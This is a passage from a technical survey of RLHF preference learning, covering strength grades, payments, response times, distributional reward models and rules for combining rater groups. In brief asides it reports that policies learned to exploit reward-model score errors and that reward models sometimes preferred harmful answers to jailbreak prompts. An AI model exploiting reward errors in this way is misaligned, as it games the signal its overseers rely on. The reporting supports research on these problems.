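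$$\frac{P(\text{all pick } A)}{P(\text{all pick } B)} = \prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}.$$

If raters choose independently and each follows the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a panel unanimously chooses one response rather than the other equal the sum of its members' utility differences. Dividing that sum by the number of raters gives the average. In the 70/30 example, a panel of seven majority raters and three minority raters has log-odds of 7 − 15 = −8, or −0.8 per rater, which is exactly the true average. However, such a panel would agree unanimously in only about one in 10,000 comparisons.

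Keeping only unanimous pairs doesn't have this effect when a new random sample of raters judges each pair. Three random raters from the same population all pick A with probability $0.514^3$ and all pick B with probability $0.486^3$, so A still looks better. The calculation works only if every panel includes every type of rater.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss that trains the policy directly can reach the right policy if it uses pairs on which types of rater disagree. A developer who wants to use those pairs has to train separate reward models and average their scores, which takes more training and storage.

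### Choosing the best of three

Asking a rater for the best of three responses can also reveal differences that pairwise comparisons do not show. In the earlier example, raters compare a brief answer, its near-copy and a long answer, and 60% of raters like brevity. Each brief answer beats the long one 60% of the time, and the two brief answers tie. A single shared reward with a gap of 0.41 between brief and long gives the same three win shares.

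The two explanations predict different results when a rater picks the best of all three answers. Under the shared reward, the long answer wins 25% of the time, because there are two good alternatives. With divided tastes it wins 40%, because raters who prefer brief answers split their choices between the other two. Halpern and colleagues report that a 2026 paper by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proves more generally that, in a model with unobserved utilities and under suitable structural conditions, best-of-three choices identify the distribution of preferences essentially completely.

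The benefit comes from fitting a model in which raters differ to these choices. Alipour and Goyal show that simply picking the response with the most first choices instead has a distortion that grows exponentially with $\eta$ until the number of responses limits it, because similar responses split the vote.

Developers may already collect richer data than they use. When an InstructGPT contractor ranked nine responses, the ranking revealed her favourite in every group of three, but the logistic loss doesn't take into account that one person made all her choices. Keeping a rater identifier with each label, or just the original rankings, would preserve this link with almost no extra work. Rankings of a single prompt's responses may not vary enough to meet the conditions of the theorems, but unlike separate anonymous pairs, they show which choices the same rater made.

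## Asking raters how strong a preference is

Since comparisons alone can't reveal average utility, developers can ask raters how much better the chosen response is. Raters might pick a grade such as "slightly better" or "much better", or name a sum of money. Developers can also infer strength indirectly, for example from how long a rater took to choose. Each of these measures adds information to the loss that a bare choice lacks, but combining them across raters raises the problem of the common unit again, because one rater may call a response "much better" when another with the same strength of preference would call it "slightly better".

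### Putting grades into the loss

For its language model Llama 2, Meta asked raters to grade how much better the preferred response was, using four grades from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's reward models predicted the winner most accurately on pairs with the top grade and less accurately as the responses became more alike. The grades therefore carry some information, at least about which pairs have a winner that is easy to predict.

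Let $d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ be the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and let $m$ be a number that developers assign to the grade, such as 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Meta used the margin loss, which subtracts $m$ from the gap. NVIDIA later proposed a weighted loss (also called scaled Bradley-Terry), which multiplies the ordinary loss by $m$:

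$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(d-m), \qquad \ell_{\text{weighted}} = -m\log\sigma(d).$$

The gradient shows how hard a training step pushes the two scores apart. The push is $\sigma(-d)$ for the ordinary loss, $\sigma(m-d)$ for the margin loss and $m\,\sigma(-d)$ for the weighted loss. For a single pair, the values are:

| Current gap | Ordinary loss | Margin loss, $m=1$ | Margin loss, $m=3$ | Weighted loss, $m=3$ |
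|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right order, wide lead) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 (right order, narrow lead) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −3 (wrong order) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

If the model already ranks a "much better" pair correctly, the margin loss keeps widening the gap between the two scores until it is well past 3, whereas the weighted loss has almost no effect once the gap is about 3. If the model has the pair backwards, the weighted loss has a gradient almost three times as large as the margin loss does. Under the margin loss, the gradient of a single label's loss with respect to the gap never exceeds 1 in size, whatever the label's grade.

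The margin is not a target. On unanimous pairs, all three losses still push the scores apart without limit.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA's paper on the weighted loss, compares it with the margin loss in eight cases, using reward gaps of ±1 and ±3 and preference grades of 1 and 3. The averages are close, 2.48 for the margin loss and 2.36 for the weighted loss. But when the model gets a "much better" pair wrong by three points, the weighted loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00. The paper argues that this makes the weighted loss less sensitive to mistaken labels, which are more common among slight preferences. Wang and colleagues used the weighted loss for their HelpSteer3 reward models, citing the 2024 paper as evidence that this loss beats both the ordinary and the margin loss.

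A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model with variants of DPO, using preference strengths taken from scores that language models had given the responses. A larger reward model then scored the margin version's answers above those of ordinary DPO on 61.3% of prompts, compared with 53.7% for the weighted version. The two versions predicted held-out preferences about equally well (71.9% and 72.1%). The better loss may depend on whether developers are training a reward model or a policy, and on how noisy the grades are.

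### The same grades with different winners

These experiments compare losses by accuracy or win rate. When raters disagree, the loss also determines how much a strong opinion counts. In the sleep example, suppose the three raters who like brevity call the brief answer A slightly better than the thorough answer B, while the other two call B much better than A. If each response has its own free score, the fitted gap between A and B is:

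| Loss | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41 |
| Margin, $m$ = 1 and 3 | 0.40 |
| Soft labels set by grade, 0.75 and 0.95 | −0.12 |
| Weighted, $m$ = 1 and 3 | −0.69 |
| Squared error on the grades, 1 and 3 | −0.60 |

The weighted loss is a weighted vote. A gets three votes of weight 1 and B gets two votes of weight 3, so the gap is $\log(3/6) = -0.69$. One "much better" label cancels three "slightly better" labels because the developers chose the weights 1 and 3, without the raters' agreement.

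How strongly the minority feels barely affects the result under the margin loss. Each label's gradient with respect to the score gap can't exceed 1 in size, so A would stay 0.31 ahead even if the developers gave the two strong labels an infinite margin. If all five raters felt strongly, the margin loss would even widen the majority's lead. With $m=3$ on every label, the same 3-to-2 split puts A ahead by 2.32.

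The soft labels in the table turn each grade into a target probability. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades. Averaging the five targets gives A a win share of 0.47, which puts B slightly ahead. The squared-error loss, which pulls the gap towards the average grade, puts B further ahead.

HelpSteer3's filtering would drop the two strong votes for B before training with any of these losses. Collecting grades does little for a minority with strong views if developers treat those grades as outliers.

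### What a grade means

*Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that the margin, weighted and soft-label losses aren't based on a model of how people assign grades. Bradley-Terry at least makes an assumption about raters that data could contradict, but it isn't clear what would have to be true of raters for a weight of 3 to be right.

A model of grading exists in statistics, and Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out for comparison. A rater perceives the gap $d$ with some random error, and her grade depends on which interval the perceived gap falls in. If $c_j$ and $c_{j+1}$ are the boundaries of grade $j$, and $q$ is the noise scale, the probability of that grade is

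$$P(\text{grade } j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c_{j+1}-d}{q}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\frac{c_j-d}{q}\right).$$

The boundaries replace the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and developers can estimate them from how often raters use each grade. But the model assumes that all raters share the same boundaries. Suppose two raters both value A over B by 1, with a noise scale of 1. The first says "much better" when the perceived gap exceeds 0.5, which happens 62% of the time. The second says it when the gap exceeds 2, which happens 27% of the time. Pooling their grades gives the first rater more influence, even though their preferences and noise are the same. The HelpSteer3 raters managed by Scale AI gave stronger grades than those managed by Translated, possibly because they used lower boundaries.

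Even for one rater, "much better" is ambiguous. It might mean that the difference in value is large, or that she is sure which response is better. Khorasani and colleagues write the two readings as different formulas inside the logistic function:

$$\frac{d-m}{q} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{d}{q}-m.$$

If $m=2$ and the noise scale is 2, the formula on the left requires a gap of 2 and the one on the right requires a gap of 4, because its margin is in units of noise. A rater who thinks one medical answer is far safer but isn't certain of the facts might give a high grade under the first interpretation and a low grade under the second.

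The researchers let the noise scale vary from prompt to prompt. They trained five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and recorded each policy's score gaps on the remaining fifth. They then fitted a network that predicts $q$ from the prompt, limited its predictions to between 0.5 and 2, and used them to train the final policy. They proved that a prompt's scale can't be determined from a single pair of responses, since any value of $q$ will fit with a suitable gap. All but one of the 6,765 training prompts from HelpSteer2 and 22,112 of the 22,756 from HelpSteer3 had only one pair. The network therefore has to pool information across prompts, and the researchers don't claim that its output is the raters' true noise.

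They tested the method on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. A separate reward model compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained by ordinary DPO:

| Training method | Uses strength labels | Learned noise scale | Divides by response length | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin DPO | yes | no | no | 54.8% |
| Margin DPO with learned scale | yes | yes | no | 55.8% |
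| SimPO, an existing method | no | no | yes | 58.9% |
| Length-normalised margins | yes | no | yes | 56.6% |
| Length-normalised margins with learned scale | yes | yes | yes | 65.3% |

The complete method did best, but margins alone added less than five points, and almost nothing (50.6%) with a smaller model of 1 billion parameters. SimPO, which uses no strength labels, beat margins alone. None of these comparisons tests the learned scale and the length correction together without strength labels, so they don't show how much the labels contributed to the 65.3%.

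Khorasani and colleagues also asked whether strong grades from some raters predict another rater's choice. They took pairs from HelpSteer3, held back one rater's judgement, and kept the cases in which the others agreed on the winner. The held-back rater chose the same winner 96.4% of the time when the others' average strength was at most 1.5, and 100% of the time when it was higher. But HelpSteer3's filter would produce the 100% by itself, because after filtering, raters disagree on the winner only when every rating is 1 or −1. A convincing test would need the ratings from before the filter. The researchers say their check doesn't establish whether the grades are equally spaced, or whether a strong grade reflects a large gap or only one that is large relative to the noise.

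### Asking which preference is stronger

A rater who can't reliably say how strong a preference is may still be able to say which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu and colleagues call this judgement a preference over preferences. The rater sees two pairs whose winners are already known and picks the pair with the bigger difference in quality. The pairs can come from different prompts. The idea resembles MACBETH, a method from decision analysis that builds a numerical scale from people's comparisons of differences.

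Let $d_s$ be the score gap of the stronger preference and $d_w$ that of the weaker one. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(d_s - \bar d_w\big),$$

where the bar means that training treats the weaker gap as a fixed number. The weaker pair's current gap thus serves as the margin for the stronger pair, and no one has to choose numbers for grades. Without the bar, the model could reduce the loss by ranking the weaker pair the wrong way round. The researchers applied the loss to DPO, where they also capped the margin and computed it from a slowly changing copy of the policy, because it otherwise fluctuated too much.

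Such labels do not depend on how freely a rater uses the word "much". Even if Ana writes large numbers for everything, her order of differences stays the same. Kaufmann and colleagues, citing a 1955 paper by Suppes and Winet, note that a complete and consistent order of differences is in theory enough to determine one person's utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. But the labels can't show whether Ben's preference for the soup is stronger than Ana's for the curry, since neither of them holds both preferences.

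The team tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the responses. They used the scores only to decide which of two preferences was stronger. A policy trained on randomly paired preferences beat ordinary DPO on 62.4% of prompts, while one trained with margins taken directly from the scores beat it on 61.3%, a difference within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, their length-adjusted win rates were 14.2% and 12.4%, respectively.

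They also tried making every preference the stronger member of the same number of pairs. The model then correctly predicted 80.0% of held-out preferences, against 71.1% with random pairing, but its answers beat those of ordinary DPO on only 57.8% of prompts. It had learned to predict weak preferences at the expense of strong ones. With random pairing, strong preferences are more often the stronger member of a pair, which is the side that training pushes up. A model can therefore predict more preferences correctly and still write worse answers, which is a reason not to judge strength-based methods by accuracy alone.

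In a smaller test with 5,000 preferences, GPT-4.1-mini judged which of two preferences was stronger. This method's win rate was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for margins from the scores, but the methods were about equal on RewardBench, which tests how well models rank responses. Neither experiment used human raters for these judgements, so neither tested the claim that people find them easy and natural.

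### Grading each response

Raters can also grade responses one at a time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines comparisons with labels that call each response bad, normal or good. Its reward model doesn't output a single number directly. It gives a probability to each score from 1 to 9, taken from the probabilities that the language model assigns to those digits. The probability that the chosen response wins is then

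$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p(s\mid y_w)\,\sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p(t\mid y_l),$$

the chance that a score drawn for $y_w$ exceeds a score drawn for $y_l$. The quality labels tell the model where to put its probability: on 1 to 3 for a bad response, 4 to 6 for a normal one and 7 to 9 for a good one. This anchors the scale, which comparisons alone can't do. Two good responses to different prompts should both score at least 7, whereas Bradley-Terry scores can have a different zero for each prompt.

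The researchers tested it on role-play, training on 31,000 examples with quality labels and using 500 questions with five to ten responses each. They averaged four measures, including how often the model ranked pairs correctly and how often its top choice was a good response:

| Training method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
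| Score distribution, no quality labels | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Score distribution with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The quality labels helped less consistently on general benchmarks, where an AI system had assigned most of them and people had made simple corrections. The 32-billion-parameter model gained on two of the four benchmarks but lost more on the other two, so its average fell from 74.2 to 73.9. The researchers attribute the losses to noise in the labels.

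They also argue that a distribution can represent disagreement, with one peak for each camp of raters. But they use the distribution's average as the reward, so a response that half the raters would score 9 and the other half 1 gets a 5, the same as a response that everyone finds mediocre. The anchors are also comparable across raters only if raters agree on what counts as good. A strict rater's "normal" and a lenient rater's "good" may describe the same answer, so raters who grade responses individually still lack a common unit, now for the quality of each response instead of the difference between two.

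### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum ask raters to state the strength of their preferences in money. They first prove that no training method can always select the most preferred model from ordinal labels, however many labels there are. The proof uses only two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 responds better to the first prompt, and model 2 to the second. Two developers might agree on this, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. They would supply identical labels, so any method would give them the same model, which would be the wrong choice for one of them.

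The theorem assumes that a label is a fixed fact about which response is better, so it doesn't rule out inferring strength from inconsistent choices, as Bradley-Terry does. Whitfill and Slocum reject that approach for other reasons, which they illustrate in part with their example of the spelling error and the medical advice. The theorem also doesn't cover preferences over preferences, because a single judgement about which of the two improvements matters more would settle the case in the proof.

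Their alternative asks the rater for the most she would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. If she would pay $w$ to move from response $y$ to response $y'$, the reward model minimises the squared error

$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2.$$

The gradient is proportional to the difference between the score gap and $w$, so training widens a gap smaller than $w$ and narrows a larger one. Unlike the logistic losses, this loss has a finite target for the gap even when every rater agrees. A second theorem states that with payments for every pair on every prompt, a policy that maximises the average fitted reward is the most preferred model available. The theorem assumes that money has constant value to the rater, so an improvement worth $5 is as good as five improvements worth $1 each.

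CardinalPrefs, a public dataset collected to test the idea, contains more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Five raters, some undergraduates and some freelancers with labelling experience, ranked the two responses and typed an amount to show how strong their preference was. They reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than only ranking them. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, one response was a full explanation of data structures and the other was only a spreadsheet error code. In a pair with a low value, 0.13, both answers were accurate, but one was somewhat more formal and informative.

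The raters stated how much they would pay for an improvement, but never actually paid. Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research finding that stated and actual payments don't differ much, but they didn't check this for language-model responses. They also tried asking raters to value each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the dataset mixes both kinds of answer. In a small check, raters agreed with each other about 67% of the time. Their pay included a bonus for agreement, which may have encouraged them to guess what others would say.

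### What the payments add

Whitfill and Slocum adapted DPO to the squared-error loss and compared it with ordinary DPO trained on the same choices. On held-out pairs, the gaps from the adapted version predicted the stated payments with 56% lower squared error. They take this as evidence that the payments contain real information that Bradley-Terry doesn't recover. But the comparison favours their method, which trains a model to reduce the error being measured, while ordinary DPO doesn't train it to match the size of the payments. Even if the amounts were mostly noise, a model trained on squared error would learn to make cautious predictions and score better.

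They offer stronger evidence from an experiment with pairs of models that differ on only three prompts, so a rater can say which model she prefers overall. She also gave an ordinary choice and a payment for each prompt. Training on the payments favoured a model she liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. (They add up to more than 100% because some raters liked both models equally.) Each case used one rater's judgements to predict that same rater's overall preference, so the result supports adding up strengths within a person but doesn't test adding them across people. The researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the effect may be somewhat inflated.

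One simulation replaced the raters with a reward model and used its exact score gaps as labels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these gaps reached a higher average reward after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. This is roughly how much perfect strength labels could help, but human raters don't provide perfect labels.

With the real payments, the gains were smaller and the pattern more interesting:

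| Measure on held-out data | Ordinary DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the improvement is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the improvement is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

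The payments didn't help the model get more pairs right, and both methods did hardly better than guessing. But they shifted which pairs it got right from matters of style towards matters of substance (as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet), as a measure of strength ought to do. However, the differences are a few points from single training runs without error bars, and they varied a good deal with the coefficient $\beta$. The payment-weighted figures were 47.2% and 75.6% at $\beta = 0.01$, and 22.8% and 28.2% at $\beta = 0.25$.

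### Putting raters on one scale

In the previous section's example, 70% of raters value A over B by 1 and 30% value B over A by 5, and pooled comparisons wrongly put A ahead. If the raters stated these values as payments, the squared-error loss would fit the average preference for A over B, −0.8, and B would correctly come first. This is the strongest argument for collecting cardinal labels, but it depends on a dollar being worth the same to every rater. A wealthy rater might offer five times as much as a poor one for an improvement that matters equally to both.

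Whitfill and Slocum deal with this by dividing each rater's payments by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. If the minority's payments are about five times as large as the majority's on every prompt, this turns the 5 into a 1, the average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and A wins again. The correction is right if the minority offered more only because they were richer. But if they cared more about the answers, it removes the information the payments were supposed to provide, and the payments don't show which is true.

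Normalising by rater preserves the relative strengths of each person's preferences. A rater who usually offers $1 for an improvement but offers $5 for a particular one will still have more influence on that pair than on others. Normalising also removes any difference between people in how much they care overall, so it assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong on average. That may be a reasonable principle of fairness, similar to giving each person one vote, but it is a value judgement that the data cannot confirm.

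Normalising each rater's offers also assumes that raters see equally important prompts. In the CardinalPrefs training data, only one rater judged each pair. One rater might have judged jokes and offered $0.10 to $0.50, while another judged medical questions and offered $10 to $50. Normalising would then make the best joke count as much as the most important medical correction. Assigning prompts to raters at random would reduce this risk.

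The researchers justify the division with a theorem that multiplying rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the preference they represent. But the theorem concerns a single preference and allows only one constant for all prompts. Using a different constant for each rater changes the trade-offs between the prompts the raters judged. The researchers also take the smooth, single-peaked distribution of the normalised payments as a sign that pooling caused no serious problems. But two groups of raters on badly matched scales could produce the same shape if both gave mostly small amounts.

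Their theory avoids these difficulties because it doesn't concern a group. According to a footnote, the preference to be satisfied is the model developer's, so there is no problem of social choice. On that view, the five raters stand in for the developer, and differences between their scales are measurement errors to correct. If the raters are supposed to speak for a public with different interests, the theorems don't determine how to weigh their payments. Whitfill and Slocum mention two possible improvements, giving raters a fixed budget and inferring strength from choices between lotteries. A fixed budget would give everyone the same total influence by design, so a rule would again settle the comparison between people.

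### Response times and ResponseRank

Asking raters for amounts or grades takes effort, and the answers may be unreliable. Developers may already have indirect evidence of preference strength in their records of response times. People tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option, but a short response time can also mean that the text was short, or that the rater reads fast or was careless.

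Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to use such signals without trusting their size. It works in five steps:

1. It sorts the comparisons into groups within which the signal should mean the same thing, for example one group per rater.
2. It writes each comparison with the preferred response first.
3. It ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, with the fastest choice at the top.
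4. It adds an artificial item with a fixed score of zero to the bottom of the ranking.
5. It trains the reward model to make these rankings probable under the Plackett-Luce model, using the score gap of each comparison as its strength.

Suppose a rater made two choices, and the reward model currently gives the faster one a gap of $d_1$ and the slower one a gap of $d_2$. The probability of her ranking is

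$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1},$$

where each 1 comes from the artificial item, since $e^0=1$. With gaps of 2 and 1 the probability is 0.49, and with the gaps swapped it is 0.22, so training favours a larger gap for the faster choice. The artificial item ensures that both gaps tend to be positive, which means that the preferred response scores higher. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to $\sigma(d_1)$, the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. Comparisons without a recorded time can therefore stay in the training data.

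Because the method uses only the order of times within a group, a slow reader's times don't distort the results. The method has the same drawback as normalised payments. Every rater has a fastest choice, and the method treats it as a strong preference whether she cares a lot about the answers or hardly at all.

In simulations of utilities and response times where each group had its own speed, ResponseRank needed between 61% and 83% of the data to match a Bradley-Terry model trained on all of it. A method that converted times directly into score gaps did worse than Bradley-Terry because it treated differences in speed between groups as differences in preference strength. Shuffling the times at random removed most of ResponseRank's advantage, which suggests that the gain came from the times and not from the form of the loss.

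They then turned to MultiPref, where 227 crowdworkers had recorded choices, response times and whether each preference was slight or clear. They trained each version 30 times on different splits of the data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark mentioned above:

| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| Response time, ranked within each rater | no benefit |
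| Stated strength, ranked within each rater | +0.6 points, not statistically significant ($p=0.414$) |
| Agreement among the four raters | +3.0 points |

Response times may have failed because the workers also had to grade their preferences, rate several qualities and write justifications, which added to the recorded time. A simpler form might give less noisy times. The stated grades had only two levels, and a ranking needs comparisons that the same rater graded differently, so a large part of the data could contribute little. These results are a reason for caution about methods that rely on grades, but grades might still work with a finer scale or more labels per rater.

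Ranking pairs by agreement matched the final Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels. ResponseRank puts a pair on which all four raters agree above a pair that divides them, so it learns a large gap for the first and a small one for the second. Bradley-Terry already makes this inference from win shares, and ResponseRank applies it to each pair directly. In the sleep example, all five raters prefer B to its clumsier version C, perhaps only slightly, while A against B divides them and may matter a great deal to some. Ranking by agreement would mark B over C as the stronger preference. This method does well on a benchmark with designated right answers, because agreement is a good guide to which pairs have a clear answer. But such a benchmark can't show whether the method has learned how much the contested pairs matter to the people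 who disagree about them.

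## Modelling raters separately, or doing without a single score

Developers can also keep asking raters for plain choices and change the model they fit to the answers. They can give each response a range of scores, train several reward models, estimate each rater's preferences and combine them by an explicit rule, or train the policy on win shares without any scores. The papers below test these methods in experiments, and none reports a deployed chatbot that uses them. Developers publish too little about their training to rule out such use, but Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems still rely on majority labels.

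### A distribution of scores for each response

The 2023 paper in which Siththaranjan and colleagues linked RLHF to the Borda rule also proposes a remedy, distributional preference learning. The reward model gives each response a distribution of scores, which is meant to show how its value varies with hidden context, such as who is judging. One version uses a normal curve with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. The probability that one response beats another is then

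$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The other version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores and counts a tie as half a win. Both versions need only ordinary, anonymous comparisons.

The normal version can fit the sleep example, which no single set of scores can do. One fit gives the brief answer A a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1. The thorough answer B has a mean of 0 and its clumsier version C has a mean of −0.01, both with a standard deviation of 0.002. The predicted win shares are then 0.60 for A over B, 0.60 for A over C and 1.00 for B over C, as in the data. In this model, A pleases some raters and disappoints others, while everyone finds B and C almost equally good. However, the raters never said that B and C were close. The model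 has to place them close together because A does equally well against both.

Which response ranks best depends on how developers summarise each distribution of scores. By mean score, A comes first. By the first percentile, the score that a response falls below only 1% of the time, B comes first at −0.005, C second at −0.015 and A last at −2.08. The majority's favourite then ranks below an answer that no rater puts first. More data won't remove the need to choose between these rules, which depends on how much developers mind disappointing some of the raters.

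Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, the dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first checked whether it could detect that someone had mixed the two criteria. Their measure is

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]+\mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]},$$

the share of the variation in value that the text itself accounts for. With the normal version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. With the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the labels lowered $r^2$ both times, although the models had no record of which criterion applied to which pair. But the two versions disagree so much on the same data that a single value of $r^2$ means little without another to compare it with.

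They then returned to the jailbreak prompts, on which the standard model trained on both sets of labels had preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time:

| Model trained on both sets of labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, ranked by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
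| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A harmful answer tends to do well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so it gets a wide distribution and a low first percentile. The improvement came entirely from ranking by that percentile, since both new models did worse than the standard one when ranked by mean. This cautious ranking suits harmlessness, where one serious objection may be reason enough to reject an answer. For length or tone, it would penalise anything a minority dislikes. The experiment also tested only how reward models score fixed pairs of answers, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot on the new scores.

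### Anchor labels

Comparisons can't determine both the means and the standard deviations. Multiplying them all by ten leaves every predicted win share unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Neither change affects which response ranks first, but real datasets leave the values even less certain because many prompts have only two responses. A win share of 0.6 fits a gap of 0.36 between the means if both standard deviations are 1, which would mean that raters differ widely about the responses. It also fits a gap of 0.04 if both standard deviations are 0.1, which would mean that nearly all raters find the responses about equal.

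*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds two coarse labels per response, called anchors. One records whether the response is above a low threshold of quality, $\tau_1$, and the other whether it is above a higher one, $\tau_2$, which together sort responses into bad, normal and good. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of passing the thresholds, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ the points at which the cumulative normal curve reaches those probabilities. Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

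$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that passes the first 90% of the time and the second 30% has a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.55. Another that passes them 64% and 44% of the time has almost the same mean, 0.70, but a standard deviation of 1.96, so raters disagree about it far more.

If raters supplied these labels, they would all need to use the same thresholds. In the experiments, the labels came from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from DeepSeek's language models acting as judges. One judge's verdict on a response can't show whether people disagree about it, so the estimated spread partly reflects how well the text predicts the judge's verdict rather than how far raters differ.

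The table gives the accuracy of reward models the team trained from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. RewardBench measures agreement with designated correct answers, while PPE-P measures agreement with human preferences.

| Model | MultiPref data: RewardBench | MultiPref data: PPE-P | HelpSteer3 data: RewardBench | HelpSteer3 data: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
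| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Normal distribution, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Normal distribution, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Without anchors, the extra output for spread made little difference. Anchors helped a good deal on RewardBench but hardly at all on PPE-P. None of the other three models had access to the judge's labels, so part of the gain may come from copying a stronger model rather than from measuring disagreement. With half of the anchor labels, the model still beat nearly all the alternatives on RewardBench.

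The team also trained policies on the reward models and scored the results with a larger reward model, used as a proxy for the true reward. With majority labels, or with a normal distribution and no anchors, quality soon fell as the policy learned to exploit errors in the scores, but with anchors it held steady. When the team picked the best of several responses, ranking by a low percentile worked better than ranking by the mean. These results are useful for understanding exploitation, but a single reward model can't represent raters who want different things.

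### Several reward models

Distributional preference learning treats the scores of answers A and B as independent draws, although the same person judges both. It can show that raters disagree about A, but not that the raters who like A also like other brief answers. Separate reward models for different groups of raters preserve the connection between a group's preferences for different answers.

If developers know each rater's group, such as her country or age group, they can split the labels by group. Otherwise they can fit a mixture model, which infers the groups from the raters' choices. The fitting starts with a guess at each group's reward, calculates how likely each rater is to belong to each group, refits the rewards using those probabilities as weights, and repeats. Suppose 60% of raters like brevity and choose the shorter answer 90% of the time, while the rest choose it 20% of the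 time. A rater who picks one short answer then has an 87% chance of belonging to the first group, and one who picks three in a row has a 99% chance. But the rates of 90% and 20% also have to be estimated from the data, so mixture models need a record of who gave each label and several labels from each person. Gölz and colleagues see "no hope" of clustering raters who are anonymous and may each supply a single comparison.

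With the groups' rewards in hand, developers still have to combine them. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the policy for whichever group does worst:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big],$$

where $r_g$ is the reward of group $g$. (Developers would normally add the KL penalty.) In the earlier example, 70% of raters value A over B by 1 and 30% value B over A by 5. Set each group's reward for its less preferred response to zero. A policy that writes A with probability $p$ gives the majority $p$ on average and the minority $5(1-p)$. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at $p=5/6$, so the policy writes A 83% of the time. The result would be the same if the minority were 1% of raters.

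The max-min policy also depends on where each group's zero is set, which Bradley-Terry leaves arbitrary. Adding 2 to both of the minority's rewards changes none of its choices, but the majority is then always worse off than the minority, so the max-min policy writes A every time. The objective therefore requires a way to compare how well off the two groups are, as well as a common unit.

A different method needs no record of who gave which label. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira train a small ensemble of weighted reward models to match the share of raters who prefer each response in a pair. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. The sleep example needs only two reward models, one with 60% of the weight that ranks A over B over C, and one with 40% that ranks B over C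 over A.

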